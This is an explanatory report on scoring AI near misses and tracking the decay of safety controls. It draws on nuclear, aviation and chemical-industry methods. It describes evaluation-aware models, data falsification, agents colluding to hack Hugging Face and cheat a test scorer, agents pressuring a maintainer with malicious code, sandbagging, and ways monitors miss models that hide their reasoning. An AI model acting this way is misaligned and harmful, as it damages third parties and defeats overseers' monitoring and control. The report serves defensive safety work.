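In one of these tests, a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100. Apollo nevertheless concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because Astra was so often aware of the test and Apollo had only three days to examine it.

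More realistic tests can reduce models' awareness that they are being tested. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had Astra and Sol redo the last step of each in a simulated workspace. Astra showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these runs and Sol in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original work. A monitor flagged serious misconduct 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so stated awareness does not explain the difference. However, the monitor relied on the models' written reasoning, and Astra is less likely to write down anything incriminating.

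Souly and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, had more success making a test look real. None of the models they tested could reliably tell the test's records from those of real deployment. But it is hard to remove every clue from a test environment. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent in one of its closed environments had worked out AISI's name and the identity of a staff member.

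Awareness can also make a model behave worse. In AISI's simulation, Astra often considered that its surroundings might not be real and sometimes correctly spotted errors in them. If it attacked only when it rightly believed that nobody could be hurt, the 29.2% would overstate the danger. That possibility is not very reassuring, because in earlier incidents models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before exceeding their instructions. A tester who finds signs of awareness therefore can't simply adjust the result upwards or downwards. All these figures count only awareness that models put into words.

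### What a clean result is worth

The value of a clean result depends on how likely a dangerous model would have been to fail the test. Suppose the invented developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model would attempt a takeover in real use. A safe model always passes the test. The chance that a model is dangerous after it has passed then depends on how often a dangerous one would pass too:

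| Chance that a dangerous model passes | Chance that the model is dangerous after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% |
| 60% | 6% |
| 100% | 10% |

If a dangerous model would always recognise the test and behave well, the clean result adds nothing, however many runs it covers.

Discarding the runs in which the model mentioned a test corrects for its awareness only if the remaining runs include realistic opportunities for serious harm. After 10,000 runs without misbehaviour, the upper limit on the rate of misbehaviour is 0.03%. If the model mentioned a test in half of them, discarding those leaves 5,000 runs and raises the limit only to 0.06%. But the model may be most likely to recognise the tests that offer a chance to do serious harm, because an unguarded administrator's key looks like bait. The remaining runs would then mostly show how the model behaves when it has little to gain.

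Clean results also cover only the failures that testers thought to look for. AISI based its simulation on past incidents, which it considers a valuable method, but it regards finding new kinds of failure as an urgent open problem. Testers cannot rely on asking the model instead, because a separate AISI study of cheating in tests found that every model it checked had tried to cheat and that the models did not reliably admit it when asked.

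Tests of the barriers suffer less from this problem than tests of a model's intentions, because the testers can supply the attack. A script that tries to reach a forbidden address produces the same result whatever the agent believes about its situation. To test the action monitor, testers can instruct an agent to attempt a takeover instead of waiting for it to choose to. However, the agent might deliberately do a poor job. Astra could underperform in tests without the monitors noticing when OpenAI instructed it to. The developer should therefore have people and several different models stage the attempts, and should judge the monitor by its results against the attacker it stops least often.

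## Scoring near misses by how close they came to catastrophe

Staged tests always leave some doubt about whether a real event would go the same way. Near misses are real events, but a plain count of them doesn't show how close each one came to catastrophe. Two potentially catastrophic near misses count equally in the invented developer's register, even if three barriers were left in one and none in the other. Nuclear regulators account for this difference by scoring each near miss as the chance that it would have ended in disaster, given what had already failed.

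Scores like this are useful only if near misses resemble the disasters they are compared with. The Construction Industry Institute's *Precursors of High-impact, Low-frequency Events, Including Fatalities* (2016) offers some evidence from building sites that they do. It compared the warning signs before deaths and severe injuries with those before near misses in which a large amount of energy was released and only luck prevented injury, and could not tell the two sets apart. The 26 field cases from the second phase are a small sample, so the study could have missed a difference, but the result makes sense if chance decides whether a falling beam hits someone.

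### How the nuclear programme scores an event

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has run its Accident Sequence Precursor programme since 1979. A precursor is an event or condition that forms part of a known path to a severe event. Here the severe event is core damage, which happens when a reactor's fuel overheats. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* ranks events by the chance of core damage they left, or by how much they raised it. The analysis has four steps:

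1. Analysts read the reports that plants file about unusual events and drop those that clearly mattered little.
2. For each remaining event, they take a computer model of that plant, which contains the combinations of failures that lead to core damage and the probability of each failure.
3. They enter what happened. Equipment that failed in reality fails in the model with certainty. Everything else keeps its usual chance of failure, even if it worked on the day.
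4. They calculate the remaining chance of core damage.

The third step keeps a lucky outcome from lowering the score. If a backup generator that fails one time in 20 happened to start, the model still gives it a one-in-20 chance of failing.

For a sudden event, such as a power cut, the score is simply the remaining chance of core damage. Equipment that sat broken for a while needs a different calculation:

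score = (yearly risk with the fault − normal yearly risk) × years the fault lasted

Suppose a plant normally has a one-in-100,000 chance of core damage a year, and a broken generator raises this to five in 100,000. If the generator is broken for three months, the score is the extra four in 100,000 a year multiplied by a quarter of a year, or one in 100,000.

The *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) classes a fault as a precursor if it raised the chance of core damage by at least one in a million. A score of one in 10,000 or more makes it an "important" precursor. A sudden event must also be at least as dangerous as a standard mishap at the same plant, in which the reactor permanently loses its normal water supply and cooling, so the threshold for sudden events can be higher than one in a million.

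In March 2024 a transformer at the Waterford plant caught fire. The reactor shut down automatically, and an emergency generator had to power half of the safety equipment. Given the shutdown and the fire damage, the chance of core damage was six in a million. Waterford's threshold is 18 in a million, so the fire did not count as a precursor. A loss of outside power at the South Texas plant in July scored only four in a million but did count, because that plant has a lower threshold. The list of precursors can therefore leave out events that were more dangerous than some it includes.

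Duration also matters. At the Watts Bar plant, an operator closed the wrong valve on one cooling system while its twin was out of service for maintenance. Both systems were unavailable for only four minutes, so the event did not count as a precursor.

Plants filed 165 reports in 2024. Analysts dropped 141 at the first step and examined the other 24, which yielded nine precursors. A tenth came from an inspection. The programme found 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, fewer than in any earlier ten-year period.

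### Problems with adding up the scores

The NRC also combines the scores into a yearly index of total risk. Two important precursors, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the risk from all 74 precursors. The index therefore depends mostly on whether one of these rare events happened that year.

Hunter found no significant trend in the index or in the number of precursors, and took the lack of an increase as a sign that the industry manages its risks effectively. This is weak evidence about the important precursors, because two in a decade are compatible with a long-run average of about 0.2 to 7 per decade, by an exact Poisson calculation. A total can also hide a specific problem. Failures of emergency diesel generators caused 16 precursors in the last three years, matching the highest three-year total since the programme began.

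Adding up scores can also overstate the risk, as the invented developer's annual estimate illustrates. It assumed five takeover attempts a year and failure rates of 20%, 20%, 5% and 50% for the four barriers. If the developer scores every attempt that a barrier stops, an average year looks like this:

| Barrier that stops the attempt | Attempts a year | Score of each | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
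| Permission limits | 4 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Network isolation | 0.8 | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Action monitor | 0.19 | 2.5% | 0.475% |
| Human shutdown | 0.005 | 50% | 0.25% |
| All | About 5 | – | About 1.5% |

The total is three times the actual annual risk of 0.5%, because it counts the same chain of failures again at each barrier. Leaving out scores below a threshold reduces this problem. The total would also rise if staff reported more near misses or analysts updated the model. The scores are better for ranking events and deciding which to investigate first.

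### A simpler method from aviation

Few industries have a detailed model of every site. Aviation authorities in the European Union use the European Risk Classification Scheme, which needs much less modelling. Reviewers first judge how bad the accident could have been, based on its type and the number of people at risk. They then judge which barriers failed and which remained, giving stronger barriers more weight. They use the two judgements to place the event in a grid, with a letter for severity and a digit for how close it came to an accident.

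Suppose two full airliners are on course to collide, their crews and air traffic control all miss the danger, and the planes pass each other by chance. The event would get the worst grade for severity and close to the worst for remaining protection. If a warning system had alerted the crews in time to turn, the severity grade would be the same, but the grade for remaining protection would be better.

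The scheme needs an agreed list of barriers and weights, but no failure rates. This makes it somewhat less precise, because a grade cannot show how much a particular repair would reduce the risk. AI developers can usually list their barriers but seldom know how often those barriers fail, so for most of their near misses a grade would reflect what they know more accurately than a percentage.

### A near miss at the invented developer

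The hypothetical developer has some failure rates, so it can try the nuclear method. Suppose permission limits fail and an agent obtains an administrator's key. Network isolation then fails too, and the agent connects to an unapproved outside server. The workload reaches its time limit and ends before the agent tries to log in.

The time limit was there to save money, so the developer gives it no credit. The action monitor and human shutdown were left. Suppose both have improved since the annual estimate. The monitor now misses only 1% of attempts in the workloads it reads, but it still reads only 60% of high-risk workloads, and nobody recorded whether this was one of them. Shutdown failed in one of 20 drills, or 5%. The calculation is:

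chance that the monitor fails = 40% + 60% × 1% = 40.6%

chance that both fail = 40.6% × 5% ≈ 2%

Coverage makes most of the difference:

| What the developer knows about the monitor | Chance that the monitor fails | Score of the near miss |
|---|---|---|
| It reads 60% of high-risk workloads | 40.6% | 2% |
| It reads all of them | 1% | 0.05% |
| It was not reading this one | 100% | 5% |

If the agent had logged in and the monitor had raised no alert, the monitor's failure would have been actual rather than hypothetical, so the developer would use the 5%.

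These scores are very high by nuclear standards. An event that left a 2% chance of core damage would score 200 times the threshold for an important precursor. Even the score with full coverage would be five times the threshold.

The 2% score is very uncertain because it depends on a single failed drill. With one failure in 20 drills, the 95% confidence interval for shutdown's failure rate runs from 0.1% to 25%, so the score could be anywhere from 0.05% to 10%. One more failed drill would have doubled the estimate. Ten failures in 200 drills would give the same 5% failure rate but narrow the score's range to about 1% to 4%. Drills may also be easier than a real emergency, particularly if staff know one is coming.

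The calculation assumes that shutdown is independent of the monitor. If the person on duty heard of attempts only from the monitor, the score would be about 41%. The calculation also assumes that the agent would have gone on to attempt a takeover. If only one such agent in ten would have done so, the score would be 0.2%, but the developer has no good way of knowing the true proportion.

The developer should therefore record the score as "about 2%, possibly as high as 10%" and list the assumptions beside it. The comparison between the two levels of coverage is more reliable, because extending the monitor to every high-risk workload cuts the score by a factor of about 40 whatever the true failure rate of shutdown.

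### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is the best-documented near miss in AI so far. OpenAI published its own account, and the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research sent three investigators. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

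The agents were taking a test of hacking ability, and many had impossible tasks. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could cheat it. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of the company's production servers, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also copied four private code repositories. The scorer did not run the check they were trying to defeat, so the attack did not improve their results.

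The barriers performed as follows:

| Barrier | What happened |
|---|---|
| Isolation from other agents and the internet | It failed |
| Permission limits | They failed, although they blocked some attempts to gain wider access |
| Cyber classifiers | OpenAI had switched them off for the test |
| Monitors that read the agents' reasoning | OpenAI did not run them on these evaluations |
| Human shutdown | Staff began stopping the evaluations on 19 July, six days after the attack had ended |
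| Hugging Face's own defences | The company detected the intrusion and cut off the agents on 13 July |

Most of the information about the safeguards comes from OpenAI, because the outside investigators had agreed not to assess them. As far as the published accounts show, none of OpenAI's barriers stood between the agents and Hugging Face from 11 July. Hugging Face's own defences eventually stopped the agents, but late. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to internal datasets and credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets that other people download.

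The agents' own restraint was not a reliable barrier either. Some recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to help. But of the 533 agents that were already using the message board before the attack and were still active, more than 90% joined in.

Luck probably helped in several ways. Many agents, including all the main coordinators the investigators identified, stopped at the same time early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues do not know why. The agents were trying to cheat in a test, which gave them little reason to cause lasting damage. They also planted an altered software package in OpenAI's own systems, but OpenAI found no sign that any other workload loaded it.

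The discovery was also partly luck. A separate attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure triggered the alert on 19 July, and without that alert OpenAI might have taken longer to realise that its agents were involved. The connection might still have come out, because Hugging Face had OpenAI's server name in its records.

A plausible catastrophe would be agents altering models or software that thousands of organisations then install. Preventing this depended on Hugging Face's defences and on the agents not trying it. Nobody has measured a failure rate for either, so one reviewer could defend a 1% chance of catastrophe and another 50%. An aviation-style grade would instead reflect the very large potential harm and the fact that the developer had no working barrier of its own left. That is less precise than a percentage, but it's enough to put the event at the top of any list.

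The missing safeguards can be assessed separately. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, in tests after the incident, agents were more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software. This is OpenAI's own measurement of one kind of test, so it can't be used to score the event, but it suggests that testing without these safeguards greatly increased how often the barriers had to work.

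### The earlier warnings

The intrusion followed several smaller near misses. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some of them and failed to act on others.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent use the message board, and saw agents reach the internet without permission | Leaders who handled the July response did not know about the board |
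| 27 June | A security tool detected agents scanning the internal network, and staff traced this to the hacking test | Staff on call advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the test |
| 5 July | After agents overloaded an internal service, staff found that someone had gained administrator access to it | OpenAI rebuilt the service, removed the agents' access and resumed testing on 7 July |

On 8 July the agents were back on the internet.

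Staff could easily have worked out a rough score on 27 June. They knew that isolation between the agents had failed and that the agents were exploring the network. The classifiers were off and the reasoning monitors were not running. Human shutdown was the only usual barrier that could still be relied on, so the score was roughly the chance that people would fail to use it. Staff then advised against a shutdown. They may have judged the network scanning by the harm it had done, and it had done none.

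The response on 5 July was much stronger, but it repaired the known faults without assessing how many barriers would be left if the agents found another fault. The overload was also lucky for OpenAI, since agents that drew less attention might have kept their administrator access for longer.

OpenAI calls the intrusion a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators agrees in a personal post, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, and adds that it might be the last such warning. The earlier events were also warnings, and acting on them would have been much easier.

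### AISI's 122 runs

The AISI incident is a different sort of near miss because the testers had deliberately given up two barriers, isolation from the internet and the models' cyber safeguards. The runs took place from 25 to 28 July and covered two hacking challenges, according to AISI's technical paper, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 actions that went beyond the test.

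In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code for a public software project, then invented online identities to support the proposal and pressure the project's maintainer. SecurityBrief UK reports that the maintainer rejected the code and that AISI found no evidence of real harm. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that other agents sent malicious files to real people or left behind accounts that later agents could have used.

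The agents did not break out of AISI's closed environment, but that barrier could not prevent harm through an internet connection that the testers had provided. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the agents had already acted, so the response could only limit what came next. In the most serious case, the barrier that mattered was one person outside AISI who had not agreed to take part in the test.

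Nobody knows how often maintainers accept malicious code under this kind of pressure, and the harm would also depend on how many people use the project, so any percentage would be a guess. A grade could still record that one human barrier was left and that the testers did not control it. AISI is unsure whether the model realised that the people were real, but this doesn't affect the score, because the maintainer was real either way.

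Counting actions overstates the number of separate near misses. Claude Mythos 5's 17 actions came from nine runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol's two came from a single run. If AISI divided the 122 runs evenly among the seven models it tested, each had about 17, and Mythos 5 went beyond the test in about half of its runs. The overall figure of 8% would then describe none of the models well.

### Near misses that nobody reports or recognises

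A developer can score only the near misses it hears about. At OpenAI, an internal team and the staff on call each knew something important, but the leaders responsible for the response in July did not have all of this information. If staff report only one near miss in four, the developer loses three of every four chances to find a weak barrier before it matters. The unreported ones may well be the worst, since those are the most embarrassing to report.

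Other developers also fail to learn from the near miss, even though a fault in software that several of them use could let agents escape at any of them. Most legal reporting duties begin only when someone suffers harm, so outsiders usually learn of a near miss only if the developer chooses to disclose it. Disclosure has drawbacks, as Wijk and colleagues acknowledge. They knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators again, and this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

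A developer can't recognise some near misses because it sees only the first steps towards catastrophe. Suppose a user gets past the safeguards and obtains detailed answers about a biological weapon. The developer may never learn whether the user was a curious student or went on to buy equipment. To score the event, the developer would have to estimate the chance that this user could complete the remaining steps, which it can't observe.

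Near misses are hardest to score when they lie on a path to catastrophe that nobody has thought of. The nuclear method works because engineers have studied reactor accidents for decades, and Hunter reports that the recent precursors revealed no new ways for components to fail. AI developers know much less about how their systems can fail. On 12 May an agent in training left a note asking whether other agents had a file it needed. Two months later, hundreds of agents were using such notes to organise an attack. A reviewer in May would probably have put the note in the ordinary log, because no path to catastrophe known at the time began with agents leaving each other notes.

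The developer should not give an event a score of zero just because it fits none of the paths in the bowtie diagram. It can keep a separate, unscored list of these events and reread it after every serious incident. If an entry turns out to be the start of a new path, the developer can add the path to the diagram and search its records for other cases.

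## Leading indicators that controls are weakening

Leading indicators track conditions that weaken a control, such as overdue tests and forgotten exemptions. They can warn staff in time to repair the control before it is needed, whereas a near miss exposes the weakness only after something has tested the control.

### How controls decay between tests

HSE's *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), a guide for chemical plants also known as HSG254, says that most safety systems get worse over time if nobody checks them. After a major accident, senior managers are often surprised to learn that controls they trusted had stopped working. Audits can miss the decline because they are too infrequent, or because auditors check that a system exists but not whether it works.

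Four kinds of decay have close equivalents at an AI developer:

| Decay | Chemical plant | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred maintenance | Staff postpone the repair of a faulty level gauge | Engineers postpone fixing a fault that makes the monitor skip long files |
| A bypass left in place | An operator turns off an alarm during a repair and forgets to turn it back on | An engineer exempts a workload from monitoring for one experiment, and the exemption stays |
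| Unreviewed alarms | Operators stop responding to an alarm that is usually false | Alerts wait in a queue for weeks |
| A change without a new assessment | A crew fits a different hose without checking that it suits the chemical | A team gives its agents a new model without retesting the monitor |

Bypassing a control can weaken it more than ordinary wear does. If an alarm is off for 30 days in a year and the events it should respond to are spread evenly, it fails on at least 8% of them. The safety system in Green and Bell's example, which staff tested every year, failed on only 0.7%.

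Small declines also multiply across barriers. If deadline pressure makes each of the invented developer's four barriers fail 50% more often, permission limits and network isolation each fail on 30% of takeover attempts, the action monitor on 7.5% and human shutdown on 75%. All four then fail together about five times as often, and the annual chance of a catastrophe rises from 0.5% to 2.5%. The change in the monitor would be hard to notice by itself, because 100 staged attempts would produce seven or eight misses instead of five.

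### HSE's paired indicators

HSE recommends choosing both leading and lagging indicators for each important "risk control system", a term that covers controls in the strict sense as well as the maintenance and staff competence that keep them working. Leading indicators show whether people are doing the work the system needs. Lagging indicators show whether the system has failed to achieve its purpose, even if nobody got hurt.

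A team begins with what could go wrong and lists the systems that should prevent it. For each system, the team defines success and picks a lagging indicator that would show a failure to achieve it. It then chooses leading indicators for the parts of the system that have to work every time or tend to deteriorate. HSE's worked example limits each system to two leading indicators, because busy managers soon lose interest in a long list.

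The example site has two tank farms of 80 tanks each, which store liquids such as petrol and sulphuric acid. Most of these liquids arrive by ship. If the instruments or alarms on a tank fail, staff may overfill it.

| Part of the method | Instruments and alarms at the tank farm |
|---|---|
| Desired outcome | Safety-critical instruments and alarms correctly show when conditions go beyond safe limits |
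| Lagging indicator | Number of these instruments and alarms that fail to work as designed, in use or in a test |
| Leading indicators | Share of scheduled tests that staff completed on time; share of repairs that staff completed on time |

HSE considered counting overfilled tanks, but the chosen lagging indicator already includes the instrument failures that lead to overfilling, whether or not anything spills. One leading indicator for plant changes is the share authorised beforehand. A fall in that share would show that staff are making changes in a hurry. For emergencies, HSE counts how many shutdown systems work when tested and how many people take the correct action. It rejected the share of staff with emergency training and the share of exercises held on schedule, because neither shows whether the response works.

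Managers can also learn from differences between the leading and lagging indicators. If the leading indicators are good but the lagging one is poor, HSE concludes that the system is probably ineffective. If the reverse is true, it concludes that the leading indicators are probably too far removed from the control that matters.

The second conclusion is risky when severe events are rare, because a good result on a lagging indicator may only mean that nothing has tested the control yet. It can be wrong even at the tank farm. Suppose staff do 200 alarm tests a year and find ten faults, a rate of 5%. If they fall behind and do only 100 tests, they find about five. The lagging indicator then improves while more faulty alarms stay in service, and a manager who followed HSE's rule might drop the leading indicator that had given the right warning. Dividing the number of failures by the number of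 tests mostly solves this.

### Hopkins on leading and lagging

Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety indicators*, pointed out that HSE does not use the labels "leading" and "lagging" consistently. Its guide contains three kinds of measure: safety work done, such as the share of alarm tests completed on schedule; failures found by that work, such as alarms that fail a test; and failures in use. HSE's formal definition makes failures found in routine checks leading indicators, but its lagging indicator for the tank farm's alarms includes failures in tests.

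Hopkins, a sociologist at the Australian National University, did not think the definitions were worth settling. He cared whether an indicator measured how well the controls were working. He considered failures of controls in use the best measure, since each one brings the plant closer to a disaster. If these failures are too rare to give a meaningful rate, he thought a company should look further back along the chain of events, but only as far as it must to find something it can count.

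Measures of safety work, such as whether tests are done on time, are the least direct indicators of a control's condition. A plant can test every alarm on schedule and find many of them broken, and its alarms may all work even when the tests are late.

The same reasoning applies to near misses. The conference paper *Why a near miss is never a leading indicator* classifies a near miss as the unwanted outcome of a failed barrier and argues that companies undervalue lagging indicators. If Hopkins is right, it matters little whether near misses are called leading or lagging, and a count of them is useful when it is large enough to reveal a change.

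An AI developer can measure control failures more easily than a tank farm operator can. Its controls seldom fail in use, but it can stage hundreds of takeover attempts and count how often the controls fail. It therefore has less need to judge them by how much safety work its staff have done.

### What makes an indicator useful

Staff should be able to write down, step by step, how the weakness an indicator measures could lead to the severe event. If engineers don't retest the monitor after a model update, they may not learn that it misses the new model's attacks, and one of those attacks may then get through. The path from low attendance at a safety lecture to the same event is much longer and weaker.

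Detecting a change also requires enough observations. Small counts vary by chance, as with injury rates, so a rise from 2 to 4 between one month and the next means little, whereas a rise from 15 to 30 is unlikely to be chance.

It is harder to make indicators resistant to gaming, particularly those that measure safety work. Hopkins gives the example of counting how many people have completed a training course. Managers can in good conscience raise the number by shortening the course, but they would have to be dishonest to understate the number of equipment failures.

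Someone must have a specific action to take when an indicator gets worse. Recorded releases of hazardous material at BP's Texas City refinery rose 52%, from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004, before the explosion there in March 2005. Hopkins calls the number of releases a critical indicator that did not matter to BP.

The pipeline industry's experience shows how hard it is to satisfy all four requirements. A working group for INGAA used a survey to rate 12 candidate indicators on whether they were measurable, actionable and predictive, among other criteria. It chose the frequency of pre-job briefings, safety observations and site visits by leaders, and later added control assessments (HECA). The three original indicators count safety work, so a contractor can improve them by holding more briefings and visits without making the work safer. INGAA limits this problem by counting only briefings that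 meet minimum standards, such as naming specific hazards. But Bayona and colleagues later found that firms with better briefings had more serious injuries afterwards, so the working group may have misjudged which indicators were predictive.

### Five indicators for an AI developer

The invented developer could start with five indicators:

| Indicator | Formula | How it can improve while the control gets worse | Action when it gets worse |
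|---|---|---|---|
| Open exemptions from monitoring | Workloads per week × weeks open, added up over all open exemptions | Staff renew an old exemption as a new one, or never record it | The platform manager closes the largest exemption or adds another control |
| Age of the unreviewed alert queue | Today's date − date of the oldest unreviewed alert | Staff close alerts unread, or make the monitor less sensitive | The platform manager assigns more reviewers or cuts the number of workloads |
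| Time to detect and contain | Staged attempts contained before the deadline ÷ all staged attempts | Testers stage easier attempts | Engineers find the slowest step and automate it |
| Overdue re-tests after a model update | High-risk workloads run on an untested combination of model and monitor ÷ all high-risk workloads | Staff run a shortened test, or class a large update as minor | The new model loses network access and credentials until testers have finished |
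| Shutdown drills passed | Unannounced drills in which staff cut the agent off before the deadline ÷ all such drills | Drills always happen on weekday mornings or follow a familiar script | The shift repeats the drill, and engineers extend the automatic pause |

The formula for exemptions gives more weight to old ones, which people tend to forget. Suppose one exemption has covered 20 workloads a week for one week, another ten a week for two weeks, and a third five a week for 40 weeks. The total is 20 + 20 + 200 = 240 workloads, and 200 of them come from the exemption that covers the fewest each week. The monitor's standard already forbids exemptions for high-risk workloads, but the developer should still count exemptions for other workloads. In the earlier example, 50 of the 70 unmonitored workloads in the ordinary class turned out to have network access and credentials.

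An alert queue grows whenever alerts arrive faster than people can review them. If monitoring of ordinary workloads raises 45 alerts a week and staff can review 30, the queue grows by 15 a week. After ten weeks it contains 150 alerts, and a new one waits five weeks for review. Staff could empty the queue in an afternoon by closing every alert unread. To check whether they read the alerts, the developer can add staged ones and count how many the reviewers recognise. It should also record every change to the monitor's threshold alongside the age of the queue.

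Detection time runs from an agent's first unauthorised action to the first alert, and containment time runs from the same action until the agent is cut off. Averages of these times are misleading because they leave out undetected attempts. Suppose staff contain 90 staged attempts in two minutes each and ten difficult ones in 40 minutes each, for an average of 5.8 minutes. If a model update then makes the monitor miss the ten difficult attempts, the average falls to two minutes even though the monitor has become worse. The formula in the table avoids this problem by counting undetected attempts as failures. The deadline should depend on how quickly an agent could do serious harm.

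A late retest matters more when the agents do more work in the meantime. If the developer gives its agents a new model and retests the monitor three weeks later, 600 high-risk workloads run with an unknown miss rate. If it updates the model every six weeks and is always this late, half of the year's high-risk workloads run that way. This indicator measures safety work, so the developer should report it alongside the monitor's miss rate from each retest.

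Shutdown drills provide the fewest observations. With four drills a month, a fall in the pass rate from 95% to 85% would raise the expected number of failures from about two a year to seven, and the developer might need many months to notice. It can notice sooner by recording how long staff take in each drill, because they may slow down well before they start to miss the deadline.

### Evidence that AI controls weaken

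OpenAI has said that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor. Such a change can weaken a control even if nobody skips a test or leaves a bypass in place. A monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning may catch a plan before the agent acts on it, but it will catch less if a new model writes down less of its plan.

Suppose the invented developer's action monitor catches 97% of takeover attempts in which the agent writes out its plan and 77% of those in which it does not. If agents write out their plans in 90% of attempts, the monitor catches 95% overall. If a new model writes out its plan in only half of attempts, the monitor catches 87%. The rise in the miss rate from 5% to 13% increases the annual chance of a catastrophe from 0.5% to 1.3%. The monitor would also raise fewer alerts for the same number of attempts, which a manager could mistake for better behaviour by the model. The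 developer can measure how much the monitor depends on written reasoning by running it twice on each staged attempt, once with the reasoning hidden.

OpenAI's statement concerns one model. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) gives a broader account of how controls could decay. It reconstructs a typical developer from public documents and analyses how the developer's staff use a coding agent. One of its methods, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, examines how ordinary variation in people's work can add up to a dangerous situation without any single part failing.

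This analysis revealed a pattern that Carlucci and colleagues call "correlated control drift". Permission exceptions accumulate, staff remove monitoring rules that have never caught a real problem, and review requirements stay the same while the amount of code grows. Each decision is reasonable, but productivity pressure and fatigue from false alerts push them all towards weaker controls. This could lead to an outcome like the fivefold increase in risk from four slightly weaker barriers.

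Controls can weaken more suddenly when a developer replaces the agent's model, because the monitors are still calibrated to the old one. Carlucci and colleagues also describe a slower process in which agents write more and more of the code, tests and documentation that reviewers later use to judge new work. An agent's systematic errors can then become part of the tests that should catch them.

Another method examines how a correct command can come too late. Someone may order an agent shut down only after it has done harm, because the alert was waiting in a queue or the decision needed several approvals. A review of published safety frameworks found a related gap. It identified a named official who could temporarily expand a model's internal deployment before a full audit, but no named official who could restrict it.

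Carlucci and colleagues recommend that developers track monitoring coverage, the time from alert to intervention, the number and age of exceptions, and the amount of code per reviewer. Some of these figures are already public. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that it monitored about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic and had about 1,000 moderately severe escalations in five months, or roughly 46 a week. Anthropic has described a team that reviews about 30 summaries of flagged activity a week. These figures come from different systems, so they don't imply a backlog at either company. Outsiders would need the same figures from one company over several quarters to detect whether its controls are weakening.

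The study did not confirm that any of these patterns occurs in practice, because only developers have the necessary records. Carlucci and colleagues used language models to suggest some of the patterns, and they present them as candidates. The study gives good reasons to measure drift but is not evidence of how fast drift happens.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems*, tested whether a set of cheap evaluations can predict failures in longer simulations. They gave 13 models 29 tasks that covered 13 aspects of behaviour, such as power-seeking, hacking ability and deception. They grouped the results into three factors and multiplied them:

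loss-of-control score = misaligned motive × harmful capability × monitoring evasion

The product is high only if a model has all three to some degree. Each model then went through 400 simulated cases in 20 scenarios. A case counted as a failure if the model achieved a harmful objective and a monitor based on GPT-4.1 did not catch it.

Across the 13 models, the scores had a correlation of 0.84 with average failure rates. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.54 to 0.95. For individual combinations of model and scenario, the correlation was 0.57, so the score accounted for about a third of the variation. The score is therefore better at ranking models than at predicting in which scenarios a particular model will fail.

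The score and the failures are also more likely to correlate because each scenario was built around three of the same 13 aspects used for the score, and both were measured in simulations. In one scenario, the instructions told the agent to hide a copy of malicious code before deleting the original. A failure there may partly reflect a willingness to follow bad instructions, and the correlation may not extend to agents that go wrong without them.

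Huang and colleagues measured models at one point in time, so their study has no direct evidence of how a developer's controls decay. Their results do show why a developer should retest its controls after every change of model, even if the new model is no more capable. They found that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities but that Gemini 3 Pro failed more often, which they attribute to a difference in monitoring evasion. A developer that retested its monitor only when capability jumped would miss such a difference.

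### Do these indicators predict severe events?

Nobody has yet shown that any of the five indicators predicts a severe event at an AI developer, because there have been too few such events to test them against. Huang and colleagues predicted only simulated failures. The safety centre of IChemE, a professional body for chemical engineers, recommends leading metrics for managing problems early but cautions that they "are also not predictive of the future".

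The evidence from other industries is limited too. The link between HECA scores and serious injuries is modest and comes from one study. The rise in releases at Texas City before the explosion is a single case that people examined because the refinery exploded. To judge how well rising releases predict explosions, researchers would need to know how often releases rose at refineries that did not explode.

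A developer can test a more modest claim much sooner: that an indicator predicts how well a control performs. Suppose it runs 100 staged attempts a month and compares six months in which re-tests were overdue with six months in which they were on time, giving 600 attempts in each group. If the monitor misses 60 attempts in the overdue months and 30 in the others, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The developer would still have to check whether the groups differed in some other way, such as the difficulty of the attempts. If the miss rates are about the same, it should look for a better indicator.

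## Thresholds, reporting and incentives

When agents began scanning OpenAI's internal network in June 2026, staff had to decide on the spot whether the scanning was serious enough to stop the test, and they let the test continue. With a threshold, that decision is made in advance, before anyone has a test to finish. Thresholds only help if the figures used to apply them are reported honestly, which depends on what managers are paid for and who checks their numbers.

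### Paired indicators

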